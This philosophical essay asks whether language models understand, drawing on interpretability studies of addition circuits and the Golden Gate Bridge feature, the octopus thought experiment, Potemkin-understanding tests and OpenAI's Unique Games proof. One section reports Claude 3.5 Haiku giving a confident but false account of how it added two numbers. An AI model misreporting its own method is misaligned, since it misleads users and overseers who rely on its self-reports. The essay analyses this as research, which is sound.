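With a 2% chance of a slip at each of 30 borderline carries, the chance of making no slips is about 55%. A model that followed a different rule would get the same sums wrong in the same way each time. This model resembles a careless adder, and by the standard Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, its wrong answers count as mistakes in addition rather than correct applications of a different rule.

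Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, report a more abrupt failure. Models that were almost perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research changed the length at which this happened but did not prevent it. Kripke's argument about plus and quus implies nothing about accuracy, although the paper presents the collapse as something the argument predicts. Even if the models had been perfect at every length anyone tried, the sceptic could still have defined a quus that differed from plus at the next length. The collapse is instead evidence that training had produced a method tied to the lengths in the data.

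### A false account of the method

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total at about 92. Another used only the last digits and determined that the total ends in 5, because 6 + 9 does. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The researchers then asked the model how it had done the sum.

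When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found nothing like this school method in what the network had done. Instead of carrying the 1, the network had used its rough estimate of the sum to rule out 85.

The model's description was false, but calling it a lie would assume that the model had access to its actual method. It learned to add by predicting the answers to sums and, separately, to explain addition by predicting people's explanations. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method. The model therefore has even less access to its method than speakers have to their tacit knowledge of grammar. Most English speakers will admit that they don't know why "liked" ends in a *t* sound, whereas the model confidently gave a wrong answer.

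People also sometimes report a method of calculation they didn't use. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern, second-graders worked on problems of the form *a* + *b* − *b*, where the answer is simply *a*. Most of them started answering too quickly to have done any adding and subtracting, yet said they had done both. They began to mention the shortcut only after working on more problems. If anything, the children had noticed something about subtraction that they couldn't yet put into words, so their inaccurate reports are not a reason to conclude that they didn't understand it.

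The false report is thus poor evidence that Claude doesn't understand addition, though it is good evidence that asking the model, a common way of finding out, is unreliable. It also shows that the model has two methods. If Claude writes out the columns one by one, each written digit becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so the carry can affect later digits. Claude can then use the school method on the page, even though it doesn't use it for short sums done in one go.

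### What the circuit leaves open

A person who has seen the small network trained on a 113-hour clock answer only sums with totals below 113 can't tell which rule it follows. Its answers fit both ordinary addition and addition on the clock, just as the same answers can fit both plus and quus. Someone who examines the inside of the network can identify the rule without testing another sum. The network represents numbers as points on circles, which shows that it adds on the clock and will answer 2 when the total is 115.

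The same is true of quus itself. Nobody has found a part of Llama's addition module that switches the answer to 5 when a number reaches 57, and the module uses the same few circles for numbers below and above 57. This is a fact about the model's present state, of the kind that Kripke's sceptic said we could not produce for a person. It rules out the hypothesis that Llama computes quus about as firmly as science rules out anything.

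This evidence doesn't rule out every alternative to addition. The circles that researchers found in Llama for the small sums used in calendar problems don't distinguish 14 from 114, which is why the model sometimes answered 114 when they copied activity from one prompt to another. That activity is consistent with both ordinary addition and addition on a clock with 100 hours. More research could find larger circles, but any finite network has a limit on the numbers it can handle, and the sceptic can define a function that differs from addition only beyond that limit.

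We also can't tell from the circuit alone which answers are mistakes. The circuit explains why the network gives an answer, but whether the answer is right depends on what people built the network to do. Given 60 and 55, the small network answers 2, which is correct because Nanda and colleagues trained it to add on a clock. If they had wanted ordinary addition and had carelessly left large totals out of the training data, the same answer from the same weights would have been wrong.

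The people who wrote a language model's training text and who use its answers set the standard for it, since they use "+" for addition. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the model therefore merely conforms to the rule, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, whom a community keeps correcting, with a model under test, whose answers are only checked against a fixed list that people have already judged.

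The contrast is real but less sharp than it sounds. Developers correct a model during training, and a user who points out a mistake can get it to redo the sum, although this doesn't normally change its weights. Barman and colleagues also concede that the practice determines which answers are correct without explaining what enables anyone to produce them. If the standard for "plus" comes from a community, mapping every cell in a mathematician's brain wouldn't reveal it either.

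## What models trained on text hold about places and things

Researchers could compare Llama's sums with the right answers and Othello-GPT's internal board with the rules of the game. No set of rules covers everything people write about, and most writing concerns things outside the text, such as bridges and coconuts. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the words for such things mean. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

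### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on neighbouring islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at spotting statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can only offer something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it has never encountered a coconut or a rope. When a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

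The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use it to convey. To understand *e* is to work out *i*.
2. The training data of a language model contain only the expressions.
3. A learner can't discover a relation from one side of it alone.

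If all three are true, no amount of text is enough.

The man in Searle's Chinese room answers perfectly, but Bender and Koller expected the octopus to make mistakes that exposed its lack of understanding. They gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also thought it absurd to expect a model trained only on Java programs to work out a program's output.

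These predictions have not held up well. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models were soon giving plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and therefore retells the story so that A may never notice the switch. In this version, which is closer to Searle's, the octopus's messages still seem to mean something only because A reads them as English. Better answers can no longer refute the argument, so one has to ask what happens inside the octopus.

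### A feature for one bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They recorded its activity at the middle layer and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild that activity from a stock of fixed patterns:

activity ≈ constant + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, or feature, and each *f* is how strongly it is active. A penalty on the strengths kept most of them at zero. The largest set had room for 34 million features. About 12 million of them were active at least once in a large sample of text, and on average fewer than 300 were active at the same time. The reconstruction could miss up to 35% of the variation in the original activity. But the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what to look for, so they couldn't repeat the mistake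 of searching for black and white discs in a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours".

One feature in the model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. It was the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four most active features responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The model therefore represented both the words and the thing they name at the same time.

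The researchers checked whether the feature responds to the bridge in other languages and in images. They used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge feature was the most active feature, on average, in every sentence. It also ranked first for a photograph of the bridge, once the researchers had excluded features that a picture of Taylor Swift also activated, even though they had derived their features from text alone. A table of which English words follow which would not help a model recognise the bridge in a Greek sentence or a photograph. But Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, so the photograph doesn't show what a model can learn from text. The researchers also called the translations only a basic check, because they had no rigorous way to measure how reliably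 the feature responds when it should.

Templeton and colleagues next checked whether the feature responds only to the bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand pieces of text that activated the feature, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Essentially all of the strongest responses were to the bridge. Weaker ones also came from other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments, so only a strong response is good evidence that the text is about the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates this one has nothing to do with the bridge. The objection to the name is fair, but Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activity has the most effect on what the model writes.

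### Turning the feature up and switching it off

In the third test, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times the highest level they had seen in normal use. When asked about its physical form, the model usually answers that it is an AI and doesn't have one. The altered model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and suspension cables. Beckmann and Queloz add that it steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

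Because the feature was set far outside its normal range, the result shows in which direction it pushes the model, not how much it contributes to ordinary answers. Switching features off is a better way to measure that contribution. Templeton and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The right answer is Sacramento, and the model's most likely wrong answer was Albany. They set the active features to zero one at a time and measured how much each change weakened the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany. The five features that mattered most represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, although the sentence doesn't name the team, the city or the state. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered,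 but those for California and Los Angeles hardly did.

The researchers admit that they picked a favourable example and that some other sentences showed no interesting steps at this layer. A year later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported a stricter test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's activity for Texas and inserted activity for California, it answered Sacramento. The change produced the answer they had predicted, as the edits to Othello-GPT's board did.

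Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet bears on Bender and Koller's Java example. It responds to the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. Without intervention, the model gave 2 as the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. When the researchers fixed the feature at five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The model can evidently work out what a simple program does, and it has an internal state for addition. Its training text presumably included explanations of programs and examples of their output, as well as code.

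### Maps of places and dates

Templeton and colleagues measured how similar the patterns for different features were, and found that those closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and the Isle of Skye further still. The features are arranged by how related the places are, which only partly follows geography, since Skye's feature is near the bridge's because tourists go there.

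In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained simple probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For places around the world, the best probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in position among names it had not been trained on. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures died and when films, songs and news headlines came out.

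Some of this map may come from the probe rather than the model. When Gurnee and Tegmark kept all the places in one country out of the probe's training, the probe tended to put them in the right direction from everywhere else but not in the right spot. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to learn to convert into ours. Although a map looks more like a model of the world than a list of features does, the evidence for these maps is weaker than the evidence about Texas and California, because it still comes mainly from probes and because word counts alone contain a rough layout of this kind.

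Later work has mostly looked at things rather than places. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study that found a feature for eyes, which responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to code that draws an eye in a browser. The feature can't depend on how the symbols look, since a colon looks nothing like a line of drawing code.

### From correlate to representation

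A sceptic can accept all these responses and still deny that the feature represents anything. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing a model to studying a pond. If you throw in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Beckmann and Queloz raise the more general worry that any system that compresses text well will have internal states that correlate with whatever produced the text, and that a correlation doesn't make a state *about* something.

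For one thing, the pond does not use its states to do anything. Beckmann and Queloz take from recent philosophical work the requirement that a representation of the bridge must help to cause the system's behaviour towards the bridge, in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds. They think the amplified feature meets this requirement. It certainly helps to cause the model's behaviour, but claiming to be a bridge is not successful behaviour. The sentence about Kobe Bryant is a better example of a representation explaining success, because the model's states for Los Angeles and California helped it get the answer right.

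The pond also can't be wrong, because its ripples are whatever the letters made them, but a fuel gauge is wrong if it reads "full" when the tank is empty, because its purpose is to show how much fuel is left. Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from theories of representation, and one is that a state can be wrong in this way. The others are that internal states carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, and mirror the structure of what they represent. For the last of these, they cite studies of how models represent colours and directions. They conclude that language models meet all five conditions, but the studies they rely on examine different systems, and it would be better to have evidence of a single internal state that meets all five.

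### Can training supply a standard of error?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training determines what counts as an error for a feature like the bridge one, which nobody installed as a gauge. As Beckmann and Queloz summarise the argument, a state gets its function from a history of selection for certain effects. The function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping kept animals with hearts alive, so a heart that stops is malfunctioning even though it breaks no law of physics. Training is also a kind of selection, since it keeps changes to the weights that improve the output. If a state survived because it tracked the bridge, then tracking the bridge is its function, and a strong response to the Brooklyn Bridge is a mistake.

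Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their case particularly on models that developers have trained further with human feedback. To see why, suppose everyone wrote, as a running joke, that the Golden Gate Bridge was green. Training a model to predict text would then reward it for writing "green". People who rate answers for accuracy, and know that the bridge is orange, would reward "orange". Their ratings would tie the model's states to the bridge rather than to what people write about it. But this works only as far as the raters know the facts and care about them, and raters can also prefer an answer that merely sounds right.

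A harder problem is to say what training selected the feature for. Philosophers have long argued about whether a frog that snaps at any small dark speck has a fly detector that makes mistakes or a speck detector that doesn't. The bridge feature's weak response to Alcatraz raises the same question. It might be a small error. But training rewards the model's whole output, and a weak signal for things near the bridge may well help the model write about San Francisco, in which case the response is not an error. Selection can tell us which responses are errors only after we decide whether the feature was selected to detect the bridge alone or also things near it, and the training history seems to fit both descriptions.

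*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument would achieve even if it worked, since they refuse to treat reference as evidence of understanding. This seems to me more a complaint that their claim is small than an objection to it. They set out to explain how an internal state could be about something without a human interpreter, and they say plainly that understanding may require much more.

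The disagreement with *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) is about where the connection comes from. The paper traces it to people's dealings with the world, which are reflected in the language that models learn from, and holds that a model's reference is derivative if it exists at all. On this account, training only gives the inherited connections a stable form inside the network, and experiments like the one on the bridge show that this form has causal effects. Calling a model's reference derivative need not dismiss it, since someone in Oslo who has only read about the Golden Gate Bridge also depends on other people for her ability to refer to it, and we don't usually doubt that she can.

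### Relations, pictures and feedback

One reply to the octopus argument is to reject its first premise. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, cited by Coelho Mollo and Millière, hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. For example, someone who understands how "bachelor" relates to "married", "man" and "wedding" knows most of what there is to know about the concept, even if they have never met a bachelor. A network that places words according to how people use them can capture many such relations, including informal ones that no dictionary lists.

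Relations alone leave out some information. A complete table of distances between cities fixes the shape of the map, but the mirror image of the map has all the same distances, so you can't tell from the table which way is east. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe needed examples of real coordinates for a similar reason. A few known positions are enough to orient the whole map. An octopus that had learned everything the islanders say about coconuts, ropes and palm trees might likewise need to see only a few of these things to identify many others.

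Bender and Koller discuss a case that supports this. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences, and have to match the languages by their structure. Bender and Koller say that if these systems became very accurate, this might show that translation doesn't require understanding. Such accuracy would also show that a learner can discover a relation between two sets without being given any of the pairs. The octopus might therefore be much closer to learning the meanings than the story suggests, though this doesn't refute their third premise, since the octopus has only one of the two sets.

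The other main reply is to give the system more than text. Bender and Koller accept that their argument doesn't apply to training data that go beyond form, and that a learner with some kind of grounding data could conceivably learn meaning. They even allow that a large collection of Java code gives partial grounding, because it contains tests that pair inputs with outputs. However, they think a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise those tests. The second premise therefore doesn't cover models that learn from pictures, people's ratings, or the results of running their own code. The octopus, too, would be in a very different position if it could send A a catapult design and hear back that the rope had snapped.

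Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that linking the word "coconut" to an image only links one representation to another, which leaves unexplained what makes the image about coconuts. Searle made a similar point with his example of a man inside a robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière think senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They may be right, but pictures do help with Bender and Koller's task of picking out a coconut from a group of objects. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) cites a study in which models trained on images as well as text matched people's brain activity and their judgements about objects more closely than text-only models did.

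The same article argues that text can teach a model about the world indirectly, since people mostly write sentences to say something true and readers learn a great deal about places they never visit. It also argues that similar behaviour points to similar internal models, and reports that language models chose the right outcomes of neuroscience studies 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for human experts. The first argument is much better than the second. The models did far better than the experts, which makes the result odd evidence of similar behaviour, and Block's machine shows that even identical behaviour can have very different causes.

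### "No facts, no model of the world"

The psychologist Elan Barenholtz draws almost the opposite lesson from the success of language models. His May 2026 essay *LLMs show language does not describe reality* describes a model's code for a word as an address defined only by its position among the other addresses: "No meaning stored inside. Pure relations." The summary introducing another of his essays, *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, goes further, stating that a language model "stores no facts, no model of the world" and writes one word at a time, feeding each back in to produce the next.

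Barenholtz mentions both the maps of places and dates and Othello-GPT. His case against inner models starts from the brain, whose purpose is to produce useful behaviour. He asks why, if the senses deliver enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain shouldn't just act on that information directly. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "the world is its own best model".

This question is reasonable for a robot crossing a room, which can look at the door again, but it fits a language model poorly because the model has only its prompt to look at. The sentence about Kobe Bryant doesn't mention California, and Sacramento is the next word, so the model has no chance to write "California" first and read it back. The connection between Bryant and California has to come from the weights. Templeton and colleagues found it active in the middle of the network, and in the Dallas experiment,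 changing which U.S. state was represented inside the model changed the capital it named. Language models therefore store facts in the sense that they retain information, such as that Dallas is in Texas, and use it to answer questions. Barenholtz is right if storing a fact means keeping a sentence in a file, but it's doubtful that brains store facts that way either.

"Pure relations" can still form a model of the world. The London Underground map, for example, consists almost entirely of relations between stations. The addresses Barenholtz describes are also only the starting point, since later layers combine them with the rest of the text.

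He has a stronger case about a *model of the world*, if that means more than a large collection of facts. Under the definition adopted earlier, a world model also represents how things change, as the random-walk taxi network's did. The bridge feature represents a thing, and Llama 2's maps represent where things are, but neither shows what would happen if something moved. A model might correctly say that closing the Golden Gate Bridge would send drivers over the Richmond–San Rafael Bridge. It could have worked this out from the layout of the bay or picked it up from reports of past closures, and we couldn't find out which by amplifying the bridge feature.

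## Misapplied definitions and new proofs

A model's answer to the question of where drivers would go if the Golden Gate Bridge closed might come from reasoning or from text it was trained on. Researchers can help distinguish the two with tasks whose answers appear in no text, but two sets of results from such tasks support opposite conclusions. In 2025 researchers found that language models often failed to apply concepts they had just correctly defined. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by one of its models, of a conjecture that had been open since 2002.

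### Defining a rhyme scheme without using it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, clearly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked about them, it seemed to recognise that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

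They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

- Classification: say whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- Generation: produce an instance that meets certain conditions, such as a game in which only some players have a strictly dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do).
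- Editing: change an example so that it does or doesn't fit, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The models failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 28% of the classification questions wrong. The paper reports this as 55% because it scales the error rate so that guessing, which gets half the questions wrong, scores 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the fewest generation tasks (23%), and Qwen2-VL failed the most (62%).

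A model might consistently apply a slightly wrong idea of slant rhyme, or it might have no stable idea at all. To test this, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example, then asked them in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, did so about 2% of the time.

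### Exams written for people

Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a question or two to notice. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts examples and definitions into valid and invalid. If *f*\* is the correct interpretation, a set of questions *S* is a good exam for people when

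*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*,

for every interpretation *f* that a person might have. This is Kripke's problem about plus and quus with a practical answer, since examiners can ignore the functions that people never have in mind. They can't assume that machines never have them in mind either.

The researchers conclude that an exam made for people is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This is stronger than their argument supports. A machine that classified any poem about frogs as a haiku would misunderstand haiku in a way that no person does, but it would still fail an exam that asked about syllables. An exam is valid as long as a machine that misunderstands the concept can't answer every question correctly. The GPT-4o example shows that asking for a definition is not enough.

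Stating a definition may be a poor test of understanding even for people, so the researchers also looked at models that had both given the definition and classified several examples correctly. These models did only modestly better on ten further questions.

The claims about people have less support. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they report no human scores on the same tasks. Ryle's chess pupil could recite every maxim and still played badly, and plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy without noticing it in a friend's story. Some of the models' mistakes may also be differences of opinion, because the correct answers for the psychological biases were experts' judgements of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

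In a second, automated test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. Claude, for example, asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins (their nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents), but then graded that answer as wrong.

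The models' grades differed from the expected grade in about 31% of cases. The paper doubles this to 62%, again so that guessing scores 100%, and calls the result a lower bound on misunderstanding. Each difference shows that the model made a mistake somewhere, so 31% is a reasonable lower bound on mistakes, but the doubled figure is not.

All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Longer reasoning did not remove the problem in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself about its own examples, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks, as many as any other model. The argument about exams doesn't depend on these rates, and it applies to proofs as well as test scores.

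### What the Unique Games proof established

Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are hours on a five-hour clock, numbered 0 to 4. The rules are that *x* is one more than *y*, *y* is two more than *z*, and *z* is two more than *x*. If *x* is 0, the first two rules make *y* 4 and *z* 2, and the third rule also holds. If the third rule instead made *z* one more than *x*, no choice of numbers would satisfy all three.

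In a unique game, every rule fixes the value of one variable given the value of another. When all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. This method fails if even a few rules have to be broken, because following one of those rules makes every later value wrong.

In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that this difficulty is unavoidable. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes his claim, roughly, as being that the problem can stay extremely hard even for someone who would accept a poor approximation. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the company's results, gives the exact theorem. The proof provides a fast way to translate a formula from 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a unique game. For any small fractions ε and δ chosen in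 advance,

- if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, at least 1 − ε of the game's rules can hold together;
- if none does, at most δ of them can.

If both fractions are 0.01, anyone who could quickly tell games that are 99% solvable from games that are at most 1% solvable could also quickly solve 3SAT. A fast method for 3SAT would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

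The conjecture matters because it implies limits on how well some problems can be approximated. One such problem is placing as few guards as possible in a museum so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. A simple method is to find an unguarded corridor, put guards at both ends, and repeat. Any solution needs at least one guard for each corridor chosen this way, so the method never uses more than twice as many guards as necessary. OpenAI's model also proved, without using the conjecture, that guaranteeing any factor below two is as hard as 3SAT.

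OpenAI published a version of the Unique Games proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Some of the results released that day had no Lean version. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and the next day withdrew three and corrected 14 because of a sign error. A Lean check catches that kind of error without anyone having to understand the argument.

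### A code nobody had used before

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by "some crazy recursive construction".

A code here is a way of writing down a label so that someone can check it by reading only a few symbols. The classic "long code" records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about which label it is. With five labels there are 2⁵, or 32, such questions, and with twenty there are more than a million.

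In a noise test, the checker picks a question at random, changes it slightly and sees whether the two recorded answers agree. Suppose each label has a 1% chance of moving between the question's "yes" list and its "no" list. If the string encodes one label, the two answers differ only 1% of the time. If it encodes no label and only records whether most labels are on the "yes" list, they differ about 6% of the time when there are many labels. The checker can therefore detect the second kind of string without reading all of it.

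Moshkovitz wrote that the new code was neither the long code nor the later "short code". Dor Minzer of MIT and two students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, also used a new code to prove a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, and rushed out a 95-page preprint on September 14. Rumours of OpenAI's proof had reached Minzer by then, so the model is unlikely to have taken the idea from their preprint.

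### What "recombining patterns" would have to cover

A sceptic can say that the model only recombined patterns from its training text. If those patterns are surface statistics in the strict sense, they don't easily explain how the model produced such a long proof. If a proof has 1,000 plausible-looking steps and each has a 99% chance of being valid, the chance that all of them are valid is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A system that keeps proposing text and discards whatever fails a check can beat those odds, but it must first propose something close to a proof. It can't find one by blind search because there are too many possible texts, which is also why nobody could build Block's table. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took only the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

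The sceptic might instead mean that models recombine ideas, which is quite plausible. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. But mathematicians make discoveries that way too. A borrowed idea is useful in a proof only if its content fits the new problem, for example because a particular code does pass a noise test. Evans's second speaker also recombined familiar parts, which was the reason for crediting her with a grasp of the language's structure that the list speaker lacked.

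So a sceptic can call the Unique Games proof "recombination" only by dropping the qualifier "surface". But this is an inference from the model's output, which doesn't show which internal states represented the code or whether the model tracked the argument in any compact form. Researchers would have to answer those questions with probes and interventions, as they did for Othello-GPT and for addition in Llama.

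### Training on success as well as on text

Describing such a model as a text predictor also leaves out part of its history. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company trained it, but developers commonly give reasoning models a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program gives each one a reward *r*, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a simple version, training then changes the weights in proportion to

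(*r* − *b*) × the gradient of log *p*(attempt),

where *b* is the average reward and *p*(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to that whole attempt. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, *b* is 0.25. Each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, so the successful attempts become more likely and the others less so.

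This formula doesn't compare attempts with human writing. The network still outputs a probability for each token, but these probabilities no longer estimate how a human text would continue. In September 2026, a perfect predictor of human writing, given the opening of a paper claiming to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, should have predicted a flawed argument, because every human attempt until then had failed. Prediction is still important because the model needs enough ability from its earlier training to succeed occasionally. If all eight attempts fail, every *r* equals *b* and the model learns nothing from them.

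Developers also run these models differently. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, as Claude can when it adds in columns, and an agent can also run programs and revise its work based on the results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published ten summaries of its model's reasoning, which may help mathematicians follow the proofs. The summaries are weak evidence about what happened inside the network, because a model can describe its own method wrongly, as Claude did with addition.

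This bears on Block's robot double, whose operator looks up in a manual what you would say. A network that only predicted human writers might be no more than a manual about people who understand mathematics. But in this case no writer had a proof for the network to copy, so if the network is such a manual, it must at least work well beyond anything those people had managed.

Rewards for checkable answers may also help explain how models can prove hard theorems and still misapply simple definitions. A program can check a sum or a Lean proof, but it can't easily judge whether a poem uses a slant rhyme well. The argument about exams still applies here, though. We would assume that a person who had proved the Unique Games Conjecture could explain the strategy, adapt it to a related problem and notice a misuse of the definitions. We know these abilities go together in people, but we need to test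 a model for each one separately.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Whether a model understands a theorem it has proved depends partly on what understanding requires beyond an accurate record of states and how they change. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use three cases from philosophy to argue that a world model is not enough for understanding, though they don't deny that AI systems can understand things.

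Their first case is a computer that Douglas Hofstadter imagined, made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, an operator sets up a row of 641 dominoes and tips the first. The dominoes fall along one path if the machine finds a divisor and along another if it doesn't. An observer who tracks every domino can explain that a certain domino on the divisor path never fell because its neighbours never fell. A much better explanation is that 641 is prime. Someone who knows that the machine tests for primes can also predict what it will do with 643, and what a version made of water pipes would do.

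The second case comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know not only whether each step of a proof is valid but also why the steps come in that order. Until they do, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice". Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds 1. Someone who only checks the steps can confirm that the result has a prime factor missing from the list. Someone who understands the proof sees that the 1 is there to leave a remainder when you divide by any listed prime, so subtracting 1 would usually work too. With 2, 3 and 5, adding 1 to the product gives 31 and subtracting 1 gives 29, both of which are new primes.

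Gupta and Pruthi give a harder example, Don Zagier's one-sentence proof from 1990. It shows that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For 13, the proof looks at the solutions of

*x*² + 4*yz* = 13

in positive whole numbers. There are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). One rule pairs the second with the third and leaves the first alone, so the number of solutions is odd. Another rule swaps *y* and *z*. Since the number is odd, this rule must also leave a solution alone, and a solution that survives the swap has *y* = *z*. Here it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2². For larger primes the first rule needs a strange formula with three cases. Anyone can check the formula, but many mathematicians who have done so still feel that they don't understand where it came from.

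Lean fits this argument even better than a neural network does. It keeps an exact record of what a proof has established and what remains to be proved, and it uses that record to accept or reject each step. By the earlier definition, Lean has a model of the proof, but hardly anyone would say it understands the theorem.

The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can move only in certain orbits. Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a person who can picture the orbits but doesn't know what Bohr wanted to explain does not understand the theory as a solution to a problem. This case counts against Othello-GPT more than against a language model, because a language model's training text contains many accounts of why Bohr proposed his theory.

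One reply is that a world model could include richer states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can contain anything, the framework can absorb every counterexample and explains nothing. That is a fair worry about the framework, but claims about a particular network can be tested. If a network represents 641 as prime, changing that representation should change which path of dominoes it predicts will fall. Similar experiments decided whether Othello-GPT represents pieces as "black or white" or as "mine or yours". Gupta and Pruthi's argument is stronger for proofs, because knowing why one step is the key idea doesn't look like a further fact about the state of the proof.

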